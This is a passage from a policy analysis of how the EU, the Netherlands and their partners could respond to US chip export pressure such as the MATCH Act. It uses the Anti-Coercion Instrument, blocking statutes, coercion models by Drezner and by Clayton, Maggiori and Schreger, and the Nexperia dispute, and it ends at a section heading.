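The EU wrote its Anti-Coercion Instrument after China blocked trade with Lithuania in 2021 over the opening of a Taiwanese office in Vilnius. Under the instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), a foreign government engages in economic coercion when it applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The measure must also interfere in "legitimate sovereign choices".

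The procedure has five stages:

1. The European Commission examines the measure, on its own initiative or at someone's request. This should normally take no more than four months.
2. If the Commission finds coercion, it asks the Council, where the member states vote, to confirm the finding. The Council has eight weeks, or normally ten at most.
3. The Commission asks the foreign government to stop and offers talks, which can include mediation or international adjudication. The Council's decision also sets a period, normally up to six months, for the Commission to judge whether countermeasures are justified.
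4. If talks fail, the Commission proposes countermeasures to a committee of member states. Without a qualified majority in favour it cannot adopt them at this stage, though it can amend the proposal or take it to an appeal committee.
5. The countermeasures normally take effect within three months of adoption, which gives the other government a last chance to back down.

A qualified majority requires 55 percent of member states (15 of 27) with 65 percent of the EU's population, according to Invezz's *What is EU's anti-coercion instrument, and can it stop Trump on Greenland?* (2026). No single government can therefore veto a response. GMF's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument* notes that EU sanctions, by contrast, need every member's approval.

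The Commission can respond by raising tariffs, restricting imports or exports, excluding foreign companies from public contracts, limiting their services and investments, or suspending some of their intellectual-property rights. The list of countermeasures expressly includes restrictions on goods already under export control, so restrictions on ASML's machines would be legally possible. Any response must be proportionate and must not exceed the injury to the EU.

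### Whether the MATCH Act would count as coercion

If Congress passed the MATCH Act, the Dutch government refused to copy American controls, and the Commission opened an examination, the first parts of the definition would be easy to meet. American licensing of ASML's sales and servicing would affect trade, and the act would link that penalty to a specific change in Dutch law.

The Commission would then have to decide whether the threat was serious. The regulation's preamble limits the instrument to coercion with a sufficiently serious impact and, where there is only a threat, to credible threats. The impact on ASML could be large, since it could lose servicing income as well as sales to China. Servicing installed machines worldwide brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of total sales, according to the Global Times article *Dutch pushback over proposed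 US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026).

The credibility of the US threat is less certain. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) points out that the White House would have discretion over how strictly to apply the law, and President Trump wants good relations with Beijing. The Dutch government plans to ask Washington not to enforce the act if it passes, but an informal promise of leniency would weaken the EU's legal case and leave ASML exposed to enforcement by a later president.

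The American security argument would be the hardest part of a case under the Anti-Coercion Instrument. Officials must consider whether the foreign government has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, and the preamble gives international peace and security as an example. Dutch trade minister Sjoerdsma (2026) partly conceded the point in written answers to parliament in June, saying that the Netherlands shared its partners' general concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology.

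Sjoerdsma objects to the bill's breadth and to who decides. He told parliament in November that the restrictions went "too far" because they also covered technology that cannot make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). He also complained that Washington still allowed some advanced AI chips to go to China while demanding tighter controls from its allies. That inconsistency may be his best legal argument, because it suggests the United States could pursue its security aim without controlling Dutch exports.

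Officials must also ask whether the foreign government first tried in good faith to settle the matter. The United States could cite years of talks, including a June meeting between Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and a Dutch minister (Sterling and Alper, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). The EU could answer that talks barely count as negotiation when the penalty is already written into law.

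The MATCH Act probably meets the definition. The Commission and Council must weigh a security motive, but it doesn't automatically excuse a measure. The definition would be harder to apply to a government that delayed licences without making a demand, as Japan did in 2019, because the EU would have to establish the purpose of the delay.

### How long a response would take

The table assumes that the Commission opens its examination on the day the act becomes law and that each stage takes the longest time normally allowed. The American deadline is the 150 days in the reported compromise.

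| Event | Longest normal time | Days after the act becomes law |
|---|---|---|
| Commission finishes its examination | 4 months | About 120 |
| US deadline for partners | 150 days | 150 |
| Council confirms coercion | 10 weeks | About 190 |
| Commission finishes talks and assessment | 6 months | About 375 |
| Countermeasures take effect | 3 months | About 465 |

The EU could therefore take 15 months to respond, and the Council might not have voted by the time the American deadline passed. But none of these periods is a minimum. If the coercion is still only a threat, the EU can adopt countermeasures in advance that take effect on the same day as the threatened measure. To use that option here, it would have to complete all the votes and talks within 150 days, or a little longer if Washington extended its deadline.

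Proportionality would limit the size of the response. Even the $9 billion estimate of ASML's sales at risk equals only about 3 percent of American services exports to the EU in 2024, so the Commission could match the injury without restricting chip machines, for example by limiting a few American services or public contracts.

### Attempts to use the instrument

The EU had never used the instrument when the Greenland dispute began, according to Fortune (2026). In July 2025, when Trump was threatening a 30 percent tariff on European goods, Macron had urged the Commission to prepare it, but the EU and the US reached a trade deal later that month.

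During the Greenland dispute in January 2026, most EU governments were still sceptical about using the Anti-Coercion Instrument (Associated Press, 2026). Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argued that merely triggering it would signal unity. *EU Parliament to ask Commission to deploy trade bazooka* (Gijs and Griera, 2026) reported that on 21 January Bernd Lange, chair of the European Parliament's trade committee, expected the committee to request an investigation the following Monday. Trump dropped the tariffs on 21 January.

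European governments have started preparing earlier for the MATCH Act. On 30 November EU trade ministers discussed what to do if it passed, though Sjoerdsma would not name any measures, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position there. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", as Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports. Four days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, said his cabinet was writing to Congress with its concerns, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

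The Netherlands and its five supporters are still well short of the votes needed. They have about 45 percent of the EU's population and would need nine more governments with another 20 percent, which in practice means winning over Italy, Spain or Poland. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Governments that oppose an American bill may also hesitate to risk American tariffs on their own exports for the sake of a Dutch company.

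The Netherlands cannot easily act alone, because the EU controls trade policy and the regulation's preamble rules out national countermeasures in that area. The Dutch government can still decide on security grounds how to license exports of ASML's machines, but using those licences to retaliate would invite the accusation that South Korea made against Japan.

### Blocking statutes

The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 to counter American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for their losses. It resembles the 1980 law that Britain used in the pipeline dispute.

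The statute has a poor record against American pressure. The Commission added renewed US sanctions on Iran to the list in 2018, but large European companies, including Total and Maersk, pulled back from Iran anyway. Losing access to the American market or to dollar payments would have cost them more than a European fine.

ASML would be in an even weaker position. The Commission could add the MATCH Act to the list of foreign laws in the EU's Blocking Statute unless the European Parliament or the Council objected, normally within two months. If it did, ASML would break European law by complying with the act and risk losing its supply of Californian light sources by refusing. It could ask the Commission for permission to comply, which the statute allows when a company would otherwise suffer serious harm. But if the Commission agreed, the statute would no longer protect Dutch control over ASML's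 exports.

According to Sjoerdsma, China has a similar decree and has announced a list of foreign organisations and individuals that help carry out other countries' extraterritorial laws. ASML could therefore face Chinese penalties for obeying the United States. Sjoerdsma told parliament that EU law offered several ways to soften the effects of foreign extraterritorial rules, but would not speculate about using any of them against the MATCH Act.

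### Retaliating together

Victor Cha's 2023 article *Collective Resilience* proposes a different answer to Chinese coercion. Many of the countries that China has pressured also sell it goods it can't easily replace. Cha suggests that they promise in advance to restrict those goods together if China coerces any one of them. A small country could then rely on the group's leverage, and the group wouldn't have to restrict anything if the threat deterred China.

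In theory, the plan would work even better against the United States in the chip industry, because American AI companies depend on hard-to-replace suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

Washington could doubt the threat. Cha's group included the United States, which could protect the others militarily and absorb some of their lost trade. Without it, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be threatening the country they rely on for defence. Taiwan could hardly cut off American chip buyers over Dutch export licences. Members of Cha's group also had a common opponent. Here, the United States can offer separate exemptions, as it did to the Netherlands and Japan but not to South Korea in 2024, so each partner would have to trust the others not to accept one.

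Existing commitments do not solve this. In June 2023 the United States joined Japan, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand in a declaration against trade-related economic coercion, but the declaration was written mainly with China in mind and contains no promise to retaliate. The EU's regulation is more specific. It requires the Commission to consult or cooperate with other countries facing the same coercion, which can include coordinating their responses.

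If the MATCH Act passed, Japan would be the obvious partner for the Netherlands. The two countries could agree that neither would accept an exemption or copy the American rules without the other, and that both would publish any demand they received. Japan could join such a pact more easily than a plan for retaliation, since it would only have to withhold cooperation on new controls, not threaten American chip supplies. The pact could still break down if the United States offered Japan a good enough deal, and the Dutch would have no way to hold Japan to it.

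## When a threat against a partner works: the cases compared

A pact between the Netherlands and Japan would hold only if both governments could withstand the consequences of refusing American demands. Earlier threats give some indication of when a government can do that. Most were between the United States and its partners, but in 2025 Taiwan tried to use its chips as leverage against South Africa, a country outside the coalition.

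### Taiwan's curbs on South Africa

In October 2024 South Africa began pressing Taiwan to move its representative office from Pretoria, the administrative capital, to Johannesburg, and to accept trade-office status. In July 2025 South Africa announced that it had renamed and downgraded the office. Taiwan suspected Chinese pressure. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan's economics ministry announced that from late November exporters would need approval to ship 47 products, including chips and memory, to South Africa. Taiwan had never used its chip industry to pressure a country closely allied with China, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025).

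Taiwan suspended the plan two days later because South Africa had agreed to talk (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan suspends tech export rules after S. Africa agrees to talk*, 2025). The curbs never took effect. The ministry had posted the notice only on its own bulletin, and such a rule must appear in the Cabinet's gazette two months before it applies (Taipei Times, 2025). Little trade was at stake, since Taiwan had sold South Africa about $4 million of the listed goods the year before, according to official data in an earlier Taipei Times report (2025).

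The offer of talks did not settle the dispute. South African members of parliament backed the move to Johannesburg in October 2026, according to The Rio Times' *SA MPs Back Taiwan Office Move on 14 October* (2026). A Russian state outlet, Sputnik, reports in *南非要求“台湾代表处”迁址三年未果，双方陷僵局* (2026) that a month later the foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told parliament the decision was not negotiable, though the office was still in Pretoria under its old name. The article adds that Taiwan owns the building and that South Africa's constitutional protection of property makes it hard to force the office out. Owning the building has probably helped Taiwan more than the chip threat did.

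Taiwan was still considering chip curbs in November 2025, when its foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, described them as "among the options under assessment", according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025).

### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the Dutch EUV licence of 2018, where the evidence suggests persuasion rather than a threat, and the American tier rule of 2025, which was poorly suited to winning concessions. It includes the South Korean plants in China because the companies had to bargain for their supplies, even though the US government made no public demand.

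| Sender and target | What the sender could withhold | Demand | Supply cut? | Result | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US against four West European countries, 1982 | American turbine parts and technology | Stop supplying the Siberian pipeline | Yes, for firms that shipped | Europeans completed the pipeline | US withdrew the controls within five months |
| Japan against South Korea, 2019 | Three chip and display materials | None stated, but probably relief from forced-labour rulings | In part: hydrogen fluoride exports fell 88% | Japanese firms got protection almost four years later | A new South Korean president settled |
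| US against the Netherlands and Japan, 2024 | Freedom to export tools made with US technology | Tighter controls on China | No | Some new Dutch controls, little on servicing | US exempted both |
| US and South Korean chipmakers, 2025–26 | Tools for their plants in China | None stated | No, but with yearly limits | SK Hynix offered a US plant, without a deal | Unresolved |
| US against countries with digital taxes, 2025 | AI chips | Drop the taxes and related rules | No | No concession clearly due to the chip threat | US did not carry it out |
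| Taiwan against South Africa, 2025 | Chips and memory | Stop downgrading Taiwan's office | No | An offer of talks | Taiwan suspended the plan after two days |
| US against eight European countries, 2026 | Low-tariff access to the US market | Sale of Greenland | No | No sale | Trump dropped the tariffs after four days |
| US against the Netherlands, Japan and others, 2026 (MATCH Act) | American parts, and freedom to export tools made with US technology | Copy US controls within 150 days | Not yet | Dutch government refused | Still before Congress |

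Senders rarely cut supply, but their threats may still work, because a government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they start. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) argued that most successful coercion should therefore end at the threat stage, and that studies of imposed sanctions understate how often pressure works. The American threat of 2024 is the best candidate here for a threat that succeeded without a cut. But three other threats in the table also ended without a cut and produced few or no concessions.

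### Why allies might yield more readily

In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Drezner (1999) starts by asking why economic pressure failed against Iraq but worked against Israel, a US ally. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but it gave up no territory. A year later, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop new settlements in the occupied territories. Israel's prime minister refused and lost the next election, and his successor agreed.

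Drezner argues that governments look beyond the immediate dispute. A target that expects many more quarrels with the sender fears that any concession will strengthen the sender next time. An ally has less of this fear, so it concentrates on the immediate harm from sanctions and concedes more to avoid it. Expecting future quarrels also makes the sender more willing to coerce an enemy than an ally, even though the enemy is less likely to concede. The sender will accept losses of its own to harm an enemy, but it sees no benefit in harming an ally and will threaten one only if the ally would suffer much more than it would.

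A simplified version of the argument needs three quantities. Let c_S and c_T be what the sender and the target would lose if trade stopped, and let k measure how much each cares about the other's gains and losses, from 0 for governments that expect no further conflict to 1 for bitter enemies. If trade stops, the sender loses c_S but counts k × c_T as a gain. It will carry out the threat only if:

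c_S < k × c_T

A target that concedes something worth x loses x, and also dislikes the sender's gain by k × x. If it refuses, it loses c_T but takes some comfort, k × c_S, from the sender's loss. The most it will concede is therefore:

x = (c_T − k × c_S) / (1 + k)

The next table applies these formulas to invented losses, with k set to 0.25 for allies and 0.8 for adversaries. The words in brackets are Drezner's own predictions.

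| Losses if trade stops | Allies | Adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Target 10, sender 2 | Concession up to 7.6 (significant) | Concession up to 4.7 (moderate) |
| Target 10, sender 5 | No threat (no attempt) | Concession up to 3.3 (minor) |

Drezner tested the idea on Russian pressure against other former Soviet republics in the 1990s. Russia coerced its adversaries more often than its allies, but the allies conceded far more. He also compared American efforts to stop nuclear programmes in South and North Korea. South Korea gave in to economic pressure in the 1970s, while the United States had to offer North Korea inducements in the 1990s. The pressure on South Korea stayed secret until afterwards, and Drezner found that states generally coerce allies more quietly than enemies. Any list of known cases, including the one above, therefore probably misses some successes.

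### How threats drive customers away

Drezner studies what happens after a sender makes a threat, while *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) covers what other countries do when they expect one.

Their model has one dominant state, which controls an input that others need. Governments first decide how far to rely on it, for example by subsidising a domestic alternative. The dominant state then makes its demands, and foreign companies accept or lose access. Let V be what a company earns with access, V° what it earns without it, and T the cost of meeting the demands. The company accepts if:

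V − T ≥ V°

The dominant state can therefore take at most V − V°, the gap between having access and losing it. The economists measure its power as log V − log V°, the same gap in proportional terms.

If the dominant state takes the whole gap, its customers keep only V°, no more than if they had never bought from it. Their governments then have a strong reason to raise V°, even if that lowers V. In the basic model, which concerns financial services such as payment systems, they cut themselves off completely. A payment system is worth more to each user when others use it too, so every country that leaves makes it less attractive to the rest. The economists call this a "fragmentation doom loop". Every country would be better off if no state could coerce the others.

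The dominant state can do better by promising to take less. Suppose access is worth 100 to a customer. Fearing that it will lose all the gains, the customer builds an alternative that gives it 85 without access, but the effort reduces the value of access to 90. The dominant state can now take only 5. If it had credibly promised to take no more than 10 percent, the customer would have had less reason to build the alternative. It would have kept 90, and the dominant state would have received 10. With μ as the promised share, the customer accepts if:

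(1 − μ)V ≥ V°

The promise has to bind. The economists suggest that this is one reason powerful countries set up international organisations whose rules also limit them.

Their model also shows why a little diversification can go a long way. When a sender withholds its goods, the effective price of the foreign supplies rises by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here ω is the sender's share of the buyer's imports and σ measures how easily the buyer can switch between foreign suppliers. Japan provided 88 percent of South Korea's photoresist imports in 2018 and 32 percent of its hydrogen fluoride imports. If σ were 2, a low value that suits specialised goods, a complete cut-off would have multiplied the effective price by about 8.3 for photoresist and 1.5 for hydrogen fluoride. If Japan's share of photoresist had been 78 percent, the photoresist multiple would have been 4.5. These estimates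 assume that buyers have time to adjust, so they do not cover the first weeks, when a plant relies on its stock.

### A worked example

Suppose a chipmaker buys a chemical from one foreign supplier, whose government threatens to stop exports unless the chipmaker's government changes a policy. The figures are invented:

- An idle plant loses $500 million a month.
- The plant has two months' stock and needs eight months to replace the supplier.
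- The supplier sells it $20 million of the chemical a month.
- Changing the policy would cost the target country $2.4 billion.
- A second source, ready in advance, would cost $300 million and cut the replacement time to three months.

If the target refuses, the plant stands idle for six months and loses $3 billion. After that it has a new supplier and nothing more to fear from the old one. Yielding is cheaper at $2.4 billion, unless the sender comes back. Let p be the chance that it returns once with a demand of the same size. The target's expected costs, in billions of dollars, are:

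- Refuse: (8 − 2) × 0.5 = 3
- Yield: 2.4 × (1 + p)
- Yield, then pay for a second source: 2.4 + 0.3 + 0.5p

The last sum is lower than it might look because, with the second source, a new cut-off would idle the plant for only one month. That would cost $500 million, so the target would refuse.

| Chance of a repeat | Refuse | Yield | Yield, then buy a second source | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
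| 10% | $3.00bn | $2.64bn | $2.75bn | Yield |
| 40% | $3.00bn | $3.36bn | $2.90bn | Yield, then buy a second source |
| 80% | $3.00bn | $4.32bn | $3.10bn | Refuse |

The second source becomes worthwhile when the chance of the threat being repeated passes about 16 percent. Between that point and 60 percent, the target complies and then develops the second source so that the same threat will not work again. The sender could easily mistake this compliance for lasting influence. Above 60 percent, the target does best to refuse at once.

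The target's inventory matters as much as trust. If it had four months' supply instead of two, refusing would cost it $2 billion, and it would refuse regardless of what it expected to happen later.

The chipmaker may not pay for this protection itself if it expects its government to yield, because its plant would then keep running while the rest of the country bore the $2.4 billion. This is a reason for public funding, such as South Korea's spending on domestic materials after 2019. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) analyzes the problem for a whole country and derives a supply target just large enough to prevent a rival from profiting from a threatened trade crisis.

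The sender would lose $160 million of sales in eight months, while the target would lose $3 billion. With k at 0.25, the value used for allies in the earlier table, the sender would accept losses of up to a quarter of the target's, or $750 million. But if the chipmaker never resumed buying from the sender, five years of lost sales would total $1.2 billion, too much for the threat to be worth carrying out. The risk of losing customers permanently helps explain why some Japanese suppliers moved production abroad after 2019.

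### Plants as hostages

Those foreign plants can also reassure a customer, because an expensive factory in the customer's country gives the supplier's government something to lose. If that government stopped exports, the customer's government could retaliate by closing, taxing or seizing the factory. Economists who study contracts call such an asset a hostage. When each side holds one, both can trade with less fear of being threatened.

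In the worked example, the sender was willing to lose up to $750 million and expected to lose $160 million in sales, so putting another $590 million of its companies' property at risk would be enough to deter it. Sumitomo Chemical's photoresist line in South Korea, at 10 billion yen (very roughly $90 million when it was announced), would fall well short of that by itself. TSMC's and Samsung's plants in the United States are worth far more.

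A country gains only limited leverage from threatening to close a partner's factory on its soil, because it usually wants the factory to keep running. South Korea, for example, would hurt its own chipmakers if it closed a Japanese photoresist line. The line probably protects South Korea more by supplying photoresist during a dispute than by giving it something to threaten, though the line may still need ingredients from Japan.

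Hostages also reassure partners only if both sides have them. Washington has a hold over ASML through ASML's California subsidiary, Cymer, but the Dutch government has no comparable American asset it could seize without harming Dutch industry. Samsung and SK Hynix are in a worse position because their plants in China depend on both Beijing's tolerance and American permission.

Ordinary trade can offer similar protection when both sides need it. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman 2026) notes that Canada sends more than three-quarters of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly sell them elsewhere. Yet a 25 percent American tariff would have disrupted car production and, by one estimate Fishman cites, cost US households about $700 each. Washington exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the average tariff actually charged was 3.1 percent. Rare earths offer the United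 States little such protection, because China needs the trade much less. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting them in 2024, while losing 30 percent of the supply of just one, neodymium, could cost the American economy more than $600 billion.

Chip materials resemble rare earths in this respect, while finished AI chips are closer to the Canadian case because Nvidia would lose many sales.

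### Where the theory fits

Taiwan's threat fits Drezner's table well. Taiwan and South Africa were already in conflict, the sums at stake were tiny, and the result was a minor concession. The 2024 threat also fits, at least partly. The Dutch and Japanese expected to keep working with Washington, their companies had a lot to lose, and the Dutch tightened their controls within months.

The other cases between allies fit Drezner's argument less well. Western Europe defied Washington in 1982, Denmark did not sell Greenland, and the Dutch government has publicly rejected the MATCH Act. Drezner allows for deadlock when a demand is non-negotiable, which covers Greenland. It might also cover Japan's dispute with South Korea, in which Moon Jae-in's government said it could not overrule the South Korean courts.

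Japan and South Korea are hard to classify because they share an ally but have no defence treaty with each other. If they count as allies, the theory predicts that South Korea would have given way sooner. Its moderate concession after a long delay is about what the theory predicts for adversaries. Drezner warned that when two countries are neither firm allies nor old enemies, it is too easy to choose the label after seeing the result.

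Drezner's model explains recent American behaviour less well. It predicts that a country will threaten an ally only if carrying out the threat would do the country itself little harm. Yet Trump threatened to withhold AI chips over digital taxes and to impose tariffs over Greenland, both of which would have hurt American companies or consumers. Perhaps Trump never intended to carry out the threats, or Washington now expects more conflict with Europe. If Europeans come to expect it too, the theory implies that they will concede less. Drezner admitted that his model treats these expectations as fixed, although a dispute could change them.

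It also treats each government as a single decision-maker. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) criticises this assumption for leaving out companies and factions, and cites Leonard Schoppa's research on American trade pressure on Japan. Schoppa found that the pressure worked better when it strengthened Japanese groups that already wanted the change. The chip cases support this, since Tokyo and The Hague both had their own reasons to restrict exports. South Korea conceded only once it had a president who wanted better relations with Japan, much as Israel had conceded only under a new prime minister.

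The effect of a threat also depends on third countries. South Korea sent about a quarter of its exports to China between 2010 and 2021, according to *South Korea's Economic Statecraft* (Sohn and Lee, 2023), which describes a country under pressure from both Washington and Beijing. A government in that position has to consider how one will respond if it yields to the other.

The fragmentation model fits South Korea after 2019 better than it fits Europe. South Korea did pay to reduce its dependence on Japan, although the industry moved some factories and did not split into separate national systems. European data centres still rely on American AI processors, despite the tier rule and the chip threat of 2025. Building an alternative to Nvidia would cost far more than qualifying a second source of photoresist.

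Clayton and colleagues also allow only one state to make threats. One version of their estimate of American power assumes that the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all withhold goods on Washington's behalf. That may be reasonable for some sanctions on a common enemy, but in the chip industry these partners are often the targets of US threats, and several control chokepoints of their own.

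Few in Washington have followed the model's advice that a dominant state should bind itself. Officials could revoke the 2024 exemption at any time, and they have since replaced South Korea's open-ended permissions with yearly ones. Fishman proposes that Congress restrict the president's power to impose sanctions on treaty allies, which would be a commitment of this kind. The MATCH Act would use the same congressional power to make pressure on allies compulsory.

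Supporters of such laws compare them to throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, which forces the other driver to swerve. Drezner replied in 1999 that American presidents usually keep control over whether to carry out the threat, because their own officials decide whether a foreign country has complied. The MATCH Act would leave those officials the same discretion.

The Dutch government also has less to lose from the act than ASML does. The government would mainly lose its say over licences, while ASML could lose its supply of American parts.

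*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses ASML to introduce the choice between pressuring a company and pressuring its government. In the paper's model, companies can be easier to coerce because each ignores how its own giving in weakens the others, while a threat against one industry can make a government change its policy in another. The first effect depends on there being many small firms, so it hardly applies to ASML. The distinction between company and government still matters, because Washington could fail to persuade The Hague and still get ASML to comply.

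## What threats between partners do to joint controls on China

Even if ASML obeyed American rules directly, joint controls would still depend on officials in The Hague, Tokyo and Seoul, who write their own rules, check customers and decide what to tell one another. Fear of a partner could weaken their work in four ways:

- Governments might share less information about licences and customers.
- They might adopt controls later or cover fewer products.
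- Their companies might remove American parts to escape US authority.
- The governments most exposed to Chinese retaliation might hold back.

A dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia offers some evidence on each.

### An American ownership rule and a Dutch order

Nexperia makes transistors and other simple chips for cars and electronics. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought a majority stake in it in 2019. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, which meant suppliers needed a licence to sell it controlled goods. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended the restrictions to Nexperia and other companies at least half owned by a listed one, with a 60-day grace period, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025).

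The next day the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the 1952 Goods Availability Act for the first time. He accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of moving money, technology and patents to another company that Zhang controlled, and of planning to close or shrink the European sites. His order let the minister block decisions that would harm production or know-how, and it required normal production to continue. It did not change Nexperia's ownership or management, though many reports called it a takeover.

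Karremans (2025), in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, gave parliament most of the dates below.

| Date (2025) | Who acted | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | United States | Officials tell the Dutch that Zhang will almost certainly have to go |
| 18 September | Netherlands | Ministry receives the first reports about transfers out of Nexperia |
| 25 September | Netherlands | Karremans decides in principle to intervene |
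| 29 September | United States | Ownership rule extends the blacklist to Nexperia |
| 30 September | Netherlands | Karremans issues the order |
| 2 October | Amsterdam court | Judges suspend Zhang at the request of other Nexperia directors |
| 4 October | China | Export restrictions on Nexperia's Chinese sites begin |
| 1 November | United States and China | The two governments announce that shipments will resume |
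| 19 November | Netherlands | Karremans suspends the order |

### Shortages at carmakers

Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain and sends them to Asia, where plants cut, package and test the chips. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

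The *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Tweede Kamer, 2025), dated 19 November, explains that China's measure required Nexperia's Chinese sites to get licences for their deliveries. Early reports had called it an export ban. Uncertainty and long waits left customers short of chips, and some had to stop production. South Korean chipmakers had feared the same from Japan's licensing in 2019. The letter also objected to export controls without clear security grounds, an objection South Korea could have made against Japan.

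Honda had to shut down plants in Mexico, although none of the measures targeted Honda, Japan or Mexico. The American rule concerned Chinese ownership, the Dutch order concerned one executive's conduct, and the Chinese restrictions concerned one company. The damage spread because carmakers held small stocks of a cheap part that they could not quickly replace.

After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year, according to Bruegel, and China agreed to allow exports of Nexperia's chips. News of the talks on Nexperia came through a White House fact sheet, according to Karremans's timeline. By then the company's Chinese and European halves had stopped working together, so the Netherlands still had a broken supply chain even though Washington had suspended the rule that helped start the dispute.

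The split continued into November 2026, when Nexperia was seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others over an alleged rival supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). The court-appointed officials overseeing the company were also looking for investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

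### How far American pressure explains the Dutch decision

DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that Karremans called the order "my own decision" and denied acting under American pressure or in coordination with Washington. In a December debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*, he said the US ownership rule had played no part in the decision. The dates he gave lend some support to this account. He said he had decided in principle four days before the rule came out and had told Washington only on the day of the order.

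But Dutch officials had known for months that Nexperia might lose access to the American market. US officials warned them at the June meeting that this could happen if the Chinese owner, Zhang, stayed on as chief executive. The minutes, included in court papers quoted in DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025), show that the US officials called it "problematic" that he still held the post. As early as March, the research firm Rhodium Group had written that Washington wanted to push The Hague to "finish the job" on Nexperia, according to van Gerven's *Nexperia-gate* (2025). The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) also lists an exemption from the American rule among the aims of its talks after the order.

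A finding by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal helps to reconcile these accounts. In February 2026 the court saw signs that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy under the threat of sanctions and stopped keeping to agreements with the Dutch ministry, according to its *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. American pressure may therefore have led Zhang to do what Karremans then intervened to stop. If so, the minister could be telling the truth about his motives even though the United States helped to cause the crisis.

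That is more plausible than either a purely Dutch decision or an American instruction. The June minutes concerned Zhang's job and contain no request for a government order. The judges also found independent reasons for concern, including an instruction to buy $200 million of wafers from another of Zhang's companies when Nexperia needed about a third of that. CSIS attributes the Dutch step only "in part" to American pressure. Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*, a Dow Jones report, goes further, saying the move came under pressure from US authorities.

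Karremans told parliament that the evidence he acted on was overwhelming, but that releasing it could endanger national security and his sources. Outsiders therefore can't check it, just as they couldn't check the Japanese trade ministry's evidence in 2019. In the Dutch case, however, a court separately examined Zhang's conduct and also found cause for concern.

### Sharing information

A partner that fears American licensing has a reason to tell Washington less about its exports. Dutch licence records, for example, can help show which Chinese plants have which machines from ASML, a Dutch company. American officials could use that information to catch a buyer who diverts a machine to a banned plant, but they could also use it to draw up the MATCH Act's plant list and then restrict ASML.

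Partners also kept information from one another in the Nexperia case, but for a different reason. Karremans told Britain, Germany and the United States about the order on the day he issued it. When members of parliament asked why he had not involved other European partners sooner, he answered that "the circle had to remain as small as possible" to prevent leaks, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch MPs show more understanding for Nexperia intervention* (2025). The June minutes were later published, which might make officials more guarded in the next such meeting.

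The United States has also reduced its contact with partners. CSIS reported in spring 2026 that the Bureau of Industry and Security had sharply cut its staff's dealings with foreign governments and restricted travel to meetings of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Experts who had negotiated earlier agreements had left. Even partners that trusted Washington completely would share less, because they have fewer American counterparts to talk to.

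### Slower or narrower rules

The Greenland threats made closer cooperation harder to defend in Dutch politics, and CSIS sees a similar effect in Japan from Trump's comments about Japan. Both countries controlled goods outside the Wassenaar lists on their own in 2023, so CSIS goes too far in saying that neither can, but new rules take time and political effort.

Threats may make partners act faster, but the evidence is weak. The Dutch acted much faster after the 2024 threat than after the American controls of 2022, but the 2024 change was smaller and already under discussion. Still, the timing does not suggest that the threat slowed them down.

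Threats between partners may damage joint controls later. If Washington rewards partners for tightening controls under threat, a government has a reason to hold back some concessions for later negotiations. For instance, a Dutch minister who voluntarily restricts servicing this year cannot offer the same restriction next year in return for an exemption.

Partners might also delay because American policy is inconsistent. Park points to reported disagreements inside the Trump administration over selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China, which raised doubts about how firmly Washington would maintain its own controls. A government that expects the United States to loosen its rules has little reason to give up sales now, whether or not it fears American pressure.

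### Removing American parts

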